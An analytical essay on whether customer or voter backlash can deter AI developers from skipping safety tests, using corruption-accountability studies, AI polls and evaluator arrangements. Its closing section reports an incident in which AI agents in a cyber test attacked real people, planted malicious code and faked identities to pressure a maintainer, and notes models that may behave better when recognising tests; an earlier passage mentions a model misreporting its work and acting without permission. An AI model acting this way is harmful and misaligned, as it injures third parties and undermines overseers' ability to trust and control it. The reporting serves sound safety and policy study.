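# Can Public Disapproval Discipline AI Developers Who Cut Safety Corners?

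## How public disapproval could make an AI company safer

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a model, they usually test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and for bad behavior, such as deceiving users. They also add safeguards that block harmful requests. This work takes time and money, and for most of the industry's history it depended on the companies' own promises. Whether a company keeps those promises when a rival is about to release a better model depends on its incentives. People often cite public anger as one such incentive. They argue that customers and citizens will turn against a company that skimps on safety, and that the company will behave because it needs them.

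The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A "large" frontier developer is one whose corporate group also took in over $500 million in the previous year. Public anger mostly affects the large developers, because they have many customers to lose.

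Cutting safety corners means saving time or money by shortening or skipping tests, weakening safeguards, withholding promised safety documents or dropping a safety commitment. For example, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its abilities, risks and safety tests (others call it a system card). A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on April 2 that the company had tested the model before release and that the card was "forthcoming". A week later, Google had still not published it.

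OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5, 2026 without a system card, though GPT-5.4 Thinking had one. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Pro as probably the best model in the world at many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, and its authors knew of no safety tests of it. OpenAI had also released GPT-5.2 Pro without a system card in December 2025. Parv, one of the post's authors, noticed only after accidentally running a biology benchmark on that model, at a cost of $6,000. The lack of a system card does not prove that OpenAI ran no safety tests, and outsiders can seldom establish that a company skipped them to save time.

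Dropped commitments are easier to document. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts that grades AI companies found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached agreed danger thresholds. Some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do.

### Disapproval, sanction, discipline

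Talk of a "backlash" tends to conflate disapproval, sanctions and discipline. Suppose a woman who pays $20 a month for a chatbot reads that its maker released the latest version untested. She thinks worse of the company and tells a pollster so. This is disapproval, a negative judgement of a company's conduct, whether or not the person acts on it. If she cancels, the company loses $20 a month, and she has imposed a sanction, which is any act that leaves the wrongdoer worse off. Lost votes, resignations and fines are also sanctions. Discipline is a change towards safer conduct made because of a sanction suffered or expected, as when the company restores the test because it has lost subscribers like her or fears losing them.

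Many people disapprove of AI companies, and disapproving takes little effort. Researchers at Santa Clara University polled 3,000 American adults in November 2023, and 55% believed that AI companies were not considering ethics when developing the technology, according to TechTarget's *AI companies losing public trust in safety* (2024). In the same poll, 48% agreed that AI was having a positive impact on their lives. A person can hold both opinions and keep paying for AI products.

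Discipline is hard to spot because a company that fears a sanction may change course before anyone imposes one. It may also act safely for reasons of its own. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in internal tests. It was less honest about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Customers had not seen the model, so OpenAI was not responding to their complaints about it. But the decision followed a summer of news about AI systems going rogue, so fear of a scandal may also have played a part, though the reasons OpenAI gave do not show whether it did.

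### The claim in five premises

The argument that public anger will make frontier developers safer needs all of the following to be true:

1. The public learns of the shortcut.
2. People blame the company for it, including people who are loyal to the company or its products.
3. They act on the blame, although safety is only one feature among many in the product they are choosing.
4. The company loses something by this even when strangers bear the risk.
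5. The company answers the loss, or the prospect of it, by becoming safer.

For public disapproval to make a company safer, customers must learn of a safety shortcut, disapprove of it, and act on their disapproval. Any of these steps can fail while the others hold. Customers never see some shortcuts. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported a warning from two AI researchers that companies often run models internally without the safeguards in place. Press coverage can help, but in a game-theoretic model by Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, developers choose safety only if reports about them are accurate enough and safety is not too expensive. Customers who do learn of a shortcut may excuse a company they like, or condemn it but remain customers because its model writes the best code.

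A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant protects herself, but a customer has little selfish reason to leave an AI company over catastrophic risks. SB 53 covers catastrophic risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property, in a single incident, for instance through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Most of the victims would probably be third parties who had never dealt with the company, and a customer would have only a small chance of being among them.

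And a company that loses customers can respond with better tests, or with a better press office.

### Why compare customers with voters

There is little direct evidence on how customers treat AI companies that skimp on safety, but a great deal on how voters treat corrupt politicians. The two situations are similar. The company or politician makes decisions that the public cannot fully see, in pursuit of interests the public does not share, and a large, scattered public can only keep or drop them. In some experiments, people condemn a corrupt candidate in principle but vote for him in practice, which suggests that customers may also stay with an AI company whose conduct they condemn.

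The comparison between AI developers and elected officials has limits. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, Fearon (1999) calls one person accountable to another when there is an understanding that the first must act in some way on the second's behalf, and when the second has the power, by formal or informal rules, to reward or sanction the first. An elected mayor meets both conditions. Customers can sanction a frontier AI developer by cancelling, but it is doubtful that the developer is understood to have a duty to act on their behalf. Fearon's examples from business are chief executives, who answer to their boards, and boards, which answer to stockholders. He does not list companies as accountable to customers or bystanders.

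Political theorists have described two ways elections might keep politicians honest. One is deterrence. Barro (1973), in *The Control of Politicians*, modelled an officeholder who can enrich himself by overspending, because the contractors he overpays return some of the money as campaign contributions, fees or a later job. Left alone, he spends more than the public wants. Voters therefore set a spending limit and re-elect him only if he stays within it. He complies as long as keeping the office is worth more to him than what he could gain by overspending now. Barro concluded that this control is only partly effective, even when there are many rivals for the job.

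Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, dropped the assumption that voters can see what the politician does. They see only how well they are faring, which in his model is

u = a × θ,

where a is the officeholder's effort and θ is luck. The officeholder knows θ before he acts; the voters never learn it. They re-elect him if u reaches a target K. He will then never work harder than a = K/θ, the least effort that saves his job, and if luck is so poor that K/θ would cost him more than the office is worth, he makes no effort at all. With K = 10, for example, he needs an effort of 5 when θ is 2 and an effort of 20 when θ is 0.5, and he may well give up in the second case. Voters who ask too much get nothing in bad years, and voters who ask too little get a lazy incumbent in good ones. Ferejohn took a constant target to be best. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in *Incumbent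 performance and electoral control*, showed that this was a mistake: voters do better with targets that grow more lenient over time, which draw more effort from the politician early on.

When the danger is a rare disaster, luck makes it hard to discipline developers by their results. A developer that skipped its tests and had no accident has the same record as one that ran them and had none. Customers who judge by results, as the voters in Ferejohn's model do, would reward both equally until an accident happened, and might then punish a careful company that was unlucky. To deter shortcuts, customers would have to judge the conduct itself, so it matters even more that they find out about it.

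Under the deterrence theory, a customer leaves a company that cut a corner on safety, even if its product is still the best, so that this company and others expect the same next time. In Ferejohn's model, a threat counts only if voters would want to carry it out when the time came. They have no reason not to, because all the candidates are alike and voters lose nothing by replacing the incumbent with any available challenger. But AI products differ, so a customer who leaves the best one ends up with a worse product, while everyone shares the benefit of the deterrence. A company that knows this may reasonably doubt that she will leave.

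The other theory is selection, which Fearon contrasted with sanctioning poor performance. On this view, voters use elections to choose the better type of person, and a past misdeed matters as evidence of what the candidate will do next. A voter who looks only to the future will keep a dishonest politician if she still expects him to govern better than his rival, which weakens deterrence. The two theories agree when she is looking for honesty, because voting out a dishonest politician then both punishes him and selects a better one.

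A customer who wants to favour safer developers switches to whichever one she expects to be more careful. Her reasons are easier to believe than those of a customer who switches to punish a company, and her choice does some good even if no company reforms, because money and influence move towards the safer one. But she needs a safer company to move to. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and xAI an F, so a customer leaving xAI over safety has obvious alternatives. If she left any of the top three because it had weakened its promise to pause, she would have found that the other two, and Meta, had weakened theirs as well.

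### When a shortcut pays

Elections have one more advantage as an instrument of punishment. They are all or nothing, so a swing of three points can cost a politician the whole office. A company that loses three percent of its customers loses roughly three percent of its revenue. For a company, then, the size of the loss has to go into the sum, and the premises about exposure, blame and loss combine into a rule. Fear of losing customers deters a shortcut only if

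e × b × L > S,

where e is the chance that the shortcut comes to light, b is the chance that the public then blames the company, L is the revenue that leaves if it does, and S is what the shortcut saves.

A hypothetical company with yearly revenue of $20 billion can save $300 million by skipping a round of tests. There is a 30% chance that this is exposed and a 50% chance that the public then blames the company, so the chance of a backlash is 15%. In a backlash, customers who account for 2% of revenue leave for half a year, and the company loses $200 million. The expected loss is $30 million, a tenth of the saving, so the company skips the tests.

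At these odds, the company would have to lose more than 20% of its revenue for the half-year to change its mind. Better information alone would not be enough. Even if exposure and blame were both certain, the company would lose $200 million and still come out $100 million ahead. A longer boycott would help more. If the same 2% stayed away for five years, the expected loss would reach $300 million and the company would break even. These figures somewhat overstate customers' power because they count lost revenue rather than lost profit. If serving those customers would have cost half of what they paid, the expected loss in the first version falls to $15 million and the share of revenue that must leave doubles to 40%.

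A fine of the current size hardly changes the calculation. According to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53, legislators cut the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is one three-hundredth of the hypothetical company's saving. The law may do more by raising e, the chance of exposure. A frontier developer must now publish a report on a new model no later than the day it releases it, and a large one must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, so outsiders can see the breach if a report is missing. But for models used only internally, a large developer sends summaries of its risk assessments to a state emergency office, and the legislature exempted those summaries from public-records requests.

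The rule also does not determine how a company will respond when the left-hand side grows. The company can give up the shortcut or lower e by publishing less and keeping its staff quiet. The angrier the public would be about the shortcut, the more the company gains by hiding it.

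## Why people condemn misconduct but often do not punish it

Whether a developer fears its customers depends on how many would leave after learning that it had cut corners on safety. Political scientists have often studied the similar question of how many voters abandon a politician after learning of corruption, and their estimates vary widely with the method they use.

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents different information and ask what they would do. Half might read about a mayor who improved the buses, while the other half read the same text plus a sentence saying that he took bribes. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should otherwise be alike, so any gap in their support for the mayor is the effect of that sentence. A field experiment uses random assignment to study real choices. Researchers deliver a leaflet about the actual mayor to randomly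 chosen people or neighborhoods before an election, then compare the votes of those who received it with the votes of those who did not.

*Corruption Information and Vote Share* (Incerti, 2020) is a meta-analysis that pools results from survey and field experiments. Corrupt candidates lost about 32 percentage points in the survey experiments and none in the field experiments. A mayor with 55% support would fall to 23% if voters behaved as they do in surveys, but would still win comfortably if they behaved as they do in the field.

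Incerti doubts that survey estimates describe real voting, but warns that field estimates may also miss the true effect. People in surveys probably overstate how harshly they would vote, partly because they want to appear to care about honesty (social desirability bias) and partly because rejecting an imaginary candidate has no consequences for them. In the field, the leaflet may be too weak to change a vote, and many of its intended readers may never read it.

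The implications for AI companies depend on which figure is further off. If surveys exaggerate how much people punish misconduct, angry answers to pollsters are a poor guide to how many customers will cancel. If field experiments understate it because hardly anyone reads a leaflet, a safety shortcut that made the front page might lose a company many customers.

### The same experiment in five countries

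Earlier field experiments were hard to combine because researchers had tested different messages and measured different outcomes, and because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. To avoid these problems, Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019), in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, planned seven coordinated trials, a project they called Metaketa. The teams agreed on a common message, measurements and analysis before they saw any data, and they promised to publish whatever they found. The trial in India never took place, which left one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico and two in Uganda.

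In the two months before an election, each team gave individual voters accurate, nonpartisan information about the incumbent politician or party by flyer, text message or video. The information covered legislators' work in parliament in Benin, and the misuse of municipal money in Brazil and Mexico. Most of the teams first asked voters what they already believed, so that they could tell good news from bad. For example, a voter in Benin received bad news if she thought her deputy took part in parliamentary sessions a little more than his colleagues and then learned that he took part much less. Voters had much to learn, because their beliefs were almost unrelated to the politicians' measured performance (a correlation of 0.05).

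After the election, the teams asked people how they had voted, and three of the teams used a secret-ballot method. The pooled sample had 24,007 observations. Among voters due to hear bad news, those who received it were 0.36 percentage points more likely to support the incumbent than those who did not. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from −2.80 to 3.51 points. Among voters due to hear good news, those who received it were 0.62 points more likely to support the incumbent, with an interval from −1.95 to 3.19. Neither effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, and neither is the effect on vote choice in any individual trial.

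The null result held up when the researchers re-ran the analysis in 18,886 versions, varying such things as which politicians to include and how to weight the countries. Bad news had a statistically significant effect on vote choice in 0.6% of them. The only hint of a reaction was in turnout, which bad news significantly affected in about a tenth of the versions. Some people who would otherwise have stayed at home may have voted against the incumbent.

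### Mayor Carlos

The Brazilian trial was also the best test of the gap between surveys and the field, because its researchers made the same accusation in both settings. For *Norms versus Action* (2019), Boas, Hidalgo and Melo worked with the State Accounts Court of Pernambuco, which audits mayors' accounts each year and recommends approving or rejecting them. They interviewed 3,200 registered voters in 47 municipalities, including all seven where a mayor with rejected accounts was standing again. Two or three weeks before the 2016 election, interviewers gave some of these voters a flyer with the court's verdict on their mayor and summarized it aloud. After the election, they returned and asked each voter to mark a printed ballot and put it in an envelope.

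In the survey experiment, the researchers asked voters to imagine a mayor named Carlos, who was running for re-election in another city. Under Carlos, the economy had grown, and health care and public transport had improved. Some respondents also learned that the court had rejected his accounts because of serious problems with the budget. That news made them 44 percentage points less likely to say they would vote for him. The flyer about their own mayor had almost no effect.

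Most of these voters disapproved of bad accounting. Asked whether a mayor with rejected accounts should have the right to run again, 91% said no. Even among people who knew that the court had rejected their mayor's accounts and had voted for him anyway, 83% said no.

Boas and colleagues considered several explanations for this and rejected most of them. Voters were not too cynical to care, since 59% of those in towns with rejected accounts had believed that the court approved them, and 44% said that credible news of corruption involving their mayor would surprise them. The races were close enough for votes to matter, with a typical winning margin of about nine points. Forgetting did not explain the result either, because the researchers also found no effect in an earlier pilot survey, where they told people about their own mayor's rejected accounts and immediately asked how they would vote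 if he ran.

The pilot matters because it was also a survey. People risked nothing by answering a question about a future election, and they answered it right after hearing the accusation, but they still did not turn against the mayor. So asking people what they would do is not enough to produce a 44-point drop. That drop appeared when the mayor was imaginary and voters knew only a few sentences about him, including a damning one.

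Boas and colleagues attribute the gap between how voters responded to a hypothetical mayor and to a real one mostly to the low priority voters give malfeasance and to their loyalty to local political families. When interviewers asked for the biggest problem in the municipality, people named health care, crime, jobs and a severe drought far more often than corruption. In focus groups held after the election, nobody raised the municipal accounts unprompted, even in towns whose accounts the court had rejected. When moderators asked about the town's financial management, participants talked about whether it paid its employees on time. Loyalty to political families has much of the influence in these towns that party loyalty has elsewhere. The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself, because the researchers had not specified these tests in advance and had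 too few towns with rejected accounts to test the role of families there.

Their account fits what two of them found in related studies of the same elections. When voters learned that test scores in the municipal schools had fallen, only parents with children in those schools turned against the mayor. When voters learned about their town's record of hiring health workers to fight mosquito-borne disease, only those who knew someone affected by Zika or microcephaly, a birth defect linked to Zika, punished a poor record. The harm from corruption is spread thinly over everyone, so few voters have that kind of personal stake, and the risk of an AI catastrophe is spread even more thinly.

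### Did the voters take it in?

Someone who still believes in public punishment can reply that the field figure understates the effect on people who absorbed the news, because it averages over everyone who was supposed to get the message, including people who threw the flyer away. The effect on those who absorbed it could be anywhere between zero and 32 points, so it could be large.

Dunning, Bicalho and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Analysis*, checked how well voters remembered the information from the Metaketa trials. In the five trials that measured this, voters who were meant to receive the information were only 7.2 percentage points more likely than the others to answer a question about its content correctly. The flyer in Mexico did better, with 32% of the treatment group remembering that they had received it, against 6% of the others.

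If only 7.2% of voters took in the information, and it cut their support by 32 points, as in the survey experiments, support among all voters would fall by 0.072 × 32, or about 2.3 points. The Metaketa interval for bad news includes losses of up to 2.8 points. The trials therefore cannot rule out that the few voters who took in the news punished politicians as harshly as people in surveys do.

But a memory test probably undercounts the voters who took in the news, since a person can read a flyer, weigh it and forget the details before the interviewer returns. If a quarter of the voters absorbed the news, which is close to the gap in Mexico, the interval would allow a loss of at most about 11 points among them. The Brazilian pilot is also some evidence against the dilution theory, because its participants answered just after hearing the news. The true effect on attentive voters could well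 lie between the two averages, but it is probably much closer to zero.

Better delivery of information can at least change what people believe. *Government Audits of Municipal Corruption and Belief Updating* (Torres-Raposo and Duch, 2025) reports an experiment in Chile that sent short WhatsApp videos about municipal audits to randomly chosen people in a sample of more than 5,000. The videos significantly changed people's beliefs about corruption in their local government, about equally among supporters of different parties. In the Metaketa trials, by contrast, the information had no detectable effect on how voters rated politicians' honesty and effort, so it had already failed before anyone voted.

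In the Chilean study, people's beliefs moved by about the same amount whether the audit had found a little wrongdoing or a lot. If the public reacted to AI companies this way, a company that expected to be exposed anyway would have little reason to stop at a small shortcut, because it would lose about as much goodwill for skipping one test as for skipping all of them.

A flyer also gives voters much less information than weeks of news coverage and attacks from rivals. Boas and colleagues suggest this partly explains why an earlier study of Brazilian audits, unlike theirs, found that mayors with bad audits lost heavily where a local radio station could spread the news. Publicity may also help people act together. A voter who reads a flyer alone does not know whether others have read it, and may see no point in acting by herself. Three of the Metaketa teams therefore also tried giving the information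 to groups in public. This had a large effect when the news was good, though most of that effect came from one trial, and no clear effect when the news was bad.

Some people may also react even when the average effect is zero. For *When Do Voters Punish Corrupt Politicians?*, de Figueiredo, Hidalgo and Kasahara handed out 187,177 flyers in São Paulo during a mayoral run-off in which a respected interest group had declared both candidates corrupt. The challenger lost votes over the accusation, but the incumbent did not. In *Corruption and the Voter's Decision*, de Figueiredo (2025) found that low-income voters in Brazil responded to court rulings on candidates' malfeasance, while higher-income voters did not.

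Kitamura, Takahashi and Yamada (2025) ran a survey experiment in Japan during a scandal in the ruling party. In *Misperceived Social Norms and Political Accountability*, they write that it is still contested, both in theory and in the data, whether voters effectively punish corruption. They say one reason news of corruption need not lead to punishment is what voters believe about other voters.

The choice of figure determines whether the hypothetical AI company would skip its tests. It would run them only if it stood to lose more than 20% of its revenue for half a year. If customers left at the rate at which voters in survey experiments abandon corrupt candidates, the loss would be well above that threshold. If 11% left, the company's expected loss would be $165 million against a saving of $300 million, so it would still skip the tests.

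### What people tell pollsters about AI

Most of the evidence on how the public sees AI companies comes from polls, and the answers on safety are lopsided. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely US voters conducted on June 10 and 11, 2026. The institute recruited respondents from opt-in online panels and wrote the questions itself. Asked to choose between two policies, 78% preferred requiring companies to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including guardrails against the making of bioweapons and against AI escaping human control. Another 8% preferred leaving AI unregulated and holding users responsible for anything illegal. Respondents also preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, by 65% to 22%, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans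 until they can show that they can control it.

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a larger poll by the Institute for Family Studies, which had campaigned against federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. It surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, many of them in six states chosen for their coming elections or their AI laws. Given four descriptions of AI's future, 36% of voters chose "a big threat", 35% "concerning", 21% "intriguing" and 8% "exciting". About 70% of voters wanted major fines or penalties for a company whose AI gave instructions to a terrorist, and 43% wanted them for one whose AI gave a student incorrect study help. Both sponsors want stricter rules for AI than its industry does, which is a reason to check the wording, but the margins are so wide that slanted wording is unlikely to account for all of them.

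Hundreds of millions of people around the world use AI chatbots, but this does not show that the 78% are hypocrites, because chatbot users and the voters polled are different populations. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 56% of voters were more concerned than excited about AI, but this varied from 41% of those aged 18 to 34 to 73% of those aged 65 and over. If younger people use chatbots most, as seems likely, then customers worry less than voters overall, and the worried voters often have no subscription to cancel. Companies would then have less to fear from such polls than the overall figure suggests.

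Even for people who use AI, a poll is much closer to the story of Mayor Carlos than to a vote. The respondent learns about the problem from the question and gives it her full attention for half a minute. She gives up nothing by choosing the safer option. She is also judging "companies" in general, about which she may know little else, whereas the company she would have to leave makes the assistant that helps her with her work. Social desirability bias may be weaker online than in a face-to-face survey, because there is no interviewer to impress, but online respondents also give up nothing by answering. Unlike a survey experiment, an ordinary poll has no randomly chosen comparison group, so it cannot show how much a particular piece of news about a company changes people's minds.

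Answers also depend on the alternative. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 57% chose a ban on local data centers over data centers with no AI rules, but only 38% chose the identically worded ban over data centers with AI guardrails. A customer's alternative is a rival product with its own price, strengths and safety record, which a question about AI companies in general leaves out.

Toscano and Stone ran a survey experiment about sanctions, though the targets were politicians. Each respondent considered a congressional candidate with a randomly chosen party and position on AI, such as making companies liable for harm to children or limiting states' power to regulate, and said whether the position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Respondents favored candidates who supported liability, and in the states studied most closely they turned against candidates who supported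 limits on state laws. Random assignment makes it fair to compare the positions with one another, but it does not make the size of the shift believable, and Toscano and Stone advise taking what people say about changing their votes "with a grain of salt". The same caution applies to pledges to boycott an AI product, which are easier to count than cancellations.

Customers may be even less likely than voters to punish misconduct. A single vote almost never decides an election, so a voter can punish a mayor who has been good for her town with little risk of losing him, whereas a customer who cancels is certain to lose the product. But a customer can cancel on any day of the year, and the company loses her $20 a month whether or not anyone else cancels.

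People can sincerely ask for rules against conduct that they do not punish themselves. The 83% of informed Pernambuco voters who backed a mayor and still thought the law should have kept him off the ballot were not contradicting themselves. They preferred him to the other candidates, and they would also have preferred a rule that changed the choice for everybody. Similarly, an AI customer can sincerely tell a pollster that she wants mandatory testing while she goes on paying a company that has not done it, because a law that required the test of every developer would give her the safety without making her give up a good product.

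## Whether the public can tell that corners were cut

Customers can punish an AI company for skipping a safety test only if they learn that it skipped one. If they hear only that AI companies in general are reckless, they won't know which subscription to cancel. To be useful to them, information about a shortcut must meet four conditions. It must be credible, meaning that it comes from someone with no interest in lying about it. It must be specific enough to show what the company did or failed to do, and how serious that was. People must be able to attribute the conduct to one actor. The information must also be timely, arriving while they can still act on it.

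Voters have occasionally had information that came close to passing all four.

### Audits, radio stations and leaflets

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began picking municipalities by lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spent about ten days in each town, checking accounts and inspecting construction sites. The federal comptroller's office then posted a summary of the findings online and gave it to the media. By chance, it published some towns' findings before the municipal elections of October 2004 and others' only afterwards. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) compares mayors from these two groups who had the same number of violations, so the main difference between the groups was whether voters could have known the findings when they voted.

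Ferraz and Finan counted a violation whenever the auditors found rigged procurement, diverted money or an inflated bill. For example, they counted one violation when São Francisco do Conde paid R$5 million for a road that should have cost about R$1 million and the contractor gave the mayor an apartment.

Across all 373 mayors who were eligible to stand again, publication before the election lowered the chance of re-election by 3.6 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the effect varied with the number of violations. Publication cut the re-election chances of mayors with two violations by about 7 points and of mayors with three by almost 14, while mayors with clean audits may have gained. When the findings came out before the vote, about 53% of mayors with no violations were re-elected, compared with about 20% of those with three. When they came out afterwards,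 around 40% were re-elected, almost regardless of what the auditors had found. Ferraz and Finan infer that voters already expected some corruption, since the median mayor had one violation and voters punished only those with more.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A straight line fitted to all 373 towns shows no statistically significant link between the number of violations and how much publication hurt the mayor. A curve fits better because mayors with four or more violations did slightly better than mayors with three. It gives an estimated loss of 17.7 points for mayors with three violations. Ferraz and Finan also had no direct evidence that voters had heard about the audits, though newspapers described candidates campaigning on them. In Viçosa, a small town in Alagoas, the challenger showed the findings on a large screen downtown and beat the mayor by 200 votes.

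The news had more effect in towns with a local radio station. Few Brazilians in small towns read a newspaper, and about a third of municipalities had an AM station, often with a call-in show where listeners complained about public services. In towns with one station, publishing an audit that found two violations cut the mayor's chances of reelection by 11 percentage points, and publishing a clean audit raised them by 17. Radio stations were not assigned at random, so these towns may have differed in other ways, but the result held when Ferraz and Finan controlled for education, urbanization, political competition and other media.

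Revealing a politician's misconduct can help him if voters expected worse. *Priors Rule* (Arias, Larreguy and colleagues, 2022) reports this effect in the Mexican trial of the Metaketa project. Before the 2015 municipal elections, the researchers delivered leaflets to up to 200 households in each of several hundred precincts. Each leaflet reported the share of a federal anti-poverty fund that the town government had misspent, according to an independent audit. The share ranged from 0% to 58% and averaged 21%. The leaflets raised the incumbent party's vote share by 2 percentage points on average.

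Around 60% of voters who had received no leaflet believed that the incumbent party was guilty of at least a medium level of corruption or misspending, so a leaflet reporting that a tenth of the money had been misused could come as good news. The incumbent party gained most where voters had expected the worst and the audit had found little wrong. Arias and colleagues could not afford a survey before the election, so they used interviews held afterwards in precincts that had received no leaflets to infer what voters had expected. The party also gained on average, which they explain by saying that voters prefer a known amount of misconduct to an unknown one, but this explanation came from an analysis they had not planned in advance.

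Many AI customers are probably in the same position as these Mexican voters. Most Americans in the Santa Clara University poll already thought AI companies were ignoring ethics. Someone who believes this and then reads that a company ran nine of its ten planned tests may think better of the company. The same news would hurt a company whose customers had chosen it for its caution, so a reputation for safety may make a developer more vulnerable to reports of skipped tests.

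The credibility of an accusation's source also matters, though less than one might expect. *Can Citizens Discern?* (Weitz-Shapiro and Winters, 2015) surveyed 2,002 Brazilians about an imaginary mayor who had run his town well. Some respondents heard that a federal audit had found bribery in the awarding of city contracts, some that the opposition party alleged it, and some only that it was well known. They rated how likely they were to vote for him from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very).

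| What respondents heard | Average likelihood of voting for Carlos |
|---|---|
| Nothing about corruption, or that he took no bribes | 3.38 |
| The opposition party alleged bribery | 2.37 |
| The bribery was well known | 2.18 |
| A federal audit found bribery | 2.07 |

The opposition party had an obvious motive to lie, yet its accusation did about three-quarters as much damage as the auditors'. All but the least educated respondents distinguished between the two sources, and the politically knowledgeable did so most sharply. *Information credibility and responses to corruption* (Winters and Weitz-Shapiro, 2020) replicated the result in Argentina. Since Carlos was imaginary, the drop from 3.38 is surely larger than a real mayor would suffer. The comparison between sources is sounder because respondents were randomly assigned to them.

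These studies contain less evidence on whether people can tell whom to blame. Each audit concerned one town hall with one mayor, so Brazilian voters knew who was responsible. In Mexico, mayors could not stand for re-election, so voters had to hold the mayor's party responsible. Arias and colleagues found that many voters thought the parties were much alike, and that these voters revised their opinion of the main challenger in the same direction when they learned something about the incumbent party. An AI customer who concludes from one company's shortcut that all the companies cut corners has no reason to switch.

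### What a system card can show

Most of what the public knows about a model's safety tests comes from its system card, which the developer writes. The developer also chooses the tests, runs many of them itself and decides which results to publish. Weitz-Shapiro and Winters point out that a source can be credible about one thing and not another: a Republican-leaning newspaper is more believable when it accuses a Republican. Similarly, a system card is credible when it reports that a model deceived its testers, since a company has little reason to invent that, and much less credible when it reports that all went well. The bad news in system cards is therefore the most informative part, though a company may suffer for publishing it.

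A shortcut is usually an omission from a card, which readers can notice only if they know what should have been there. A missing card is easy to spot in principle, yet even a specialist noticed only by accident that GPT-5.2 Pro had none. A card that lists nine tests when a careful company would have run twelve looks complete to almost everyone.

Nobody has settled which safety tests a careful AI company would run. Brazilian auditors could call a contract irregular because the town had not invited bids or had received fewer than the minimum number, but AI safety testing has no such minimum. SB 53 lets each large developer define the danger thresholds and choose how to test for them. Governments' own testers are still working out their methods. When several countries' AI institutes jointly tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, they focused mainly on the methods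 rather than the models' scores because the field was so young. So a company accused of testing too little can reply that its tests were adequate, and most customers have no way to judge.

In the autumn of 2026, two developers gave outside evaluators closer access. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR and three other research groups (Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an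 agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

This adds credibility, because METR has much less interest than Anthropic in finding that Anthropic's tests were adequate, and an evaluator inside the company can notice a test that nobody ran. It is still weaker than bank supervision, because banks do not choose their examiners. The right to redact makes the reports less specific. Readers cannot tell whether a blacked-out paragraph covers a trade secret or the details of a shortcut, although an evaluator whom the company cannot veto can still publish the overall verdict. Delays can do even more harm. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro three months after GPT-5.2 Pro, and at that pace a report held back for two months may describe a model that customers are about to abandon.

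### The incident of July 2026

Bad news about AI models rarely comes from anyone but their makers, but in one case it came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. On July 28, 2026, its staff noticed unusual activity during a cybersecurity test and, according to Cyber Daily, opened an investigation within an hour. They had run a hacking challenge 122 times with AI agents based on several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent had acted against real people and organizations on the internet without permission. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it.

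AISI disclosed the incident on August 4, in its *Incident Report*. The trade press covered it the next day, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* brought it to a wider audience the same week, as local radio did in Brazil. On October 23 AISI (2026) published a second study, of why the model had behaved this way, and Anthropic published its own. More headlines followed, including Arghire's (2026) *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, so many people may first have heard in October about the incident AISI had disclosed in August.

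The August report was specific and timely, appearing a week after the discovery. It came from a government body, which ought to have made it credible, but Pinsent Masons, a law firm that publishes legal news, noted that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the power of the developers' products. Unlike an audit that finds fraud, which does not flatter the mayor, a report that an AI system is dangerously good at hacking may also impress people who want to buy a capable system.

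The weak point was working out who was to blame. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Anthropic's model and 2 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI had run the test, and its technical report listed five factors that might have contributed. AISI had switched off some of both companies' built-in safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. It had also given the agents internet access without spelling out what they must not do there. A reader in August could reasonably have blamed AISI as much as Anthropic.

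The October study made it harder to blame the test alone. AISI's researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. This evidence, which bears on how Anthropic had trained the model, arrived almost three months after the incident. Newer Claude models attacked less in the study but more often remarked that the situation was a test, so the lower attack rate may reflect better behavior or a better ability to recognize tests.

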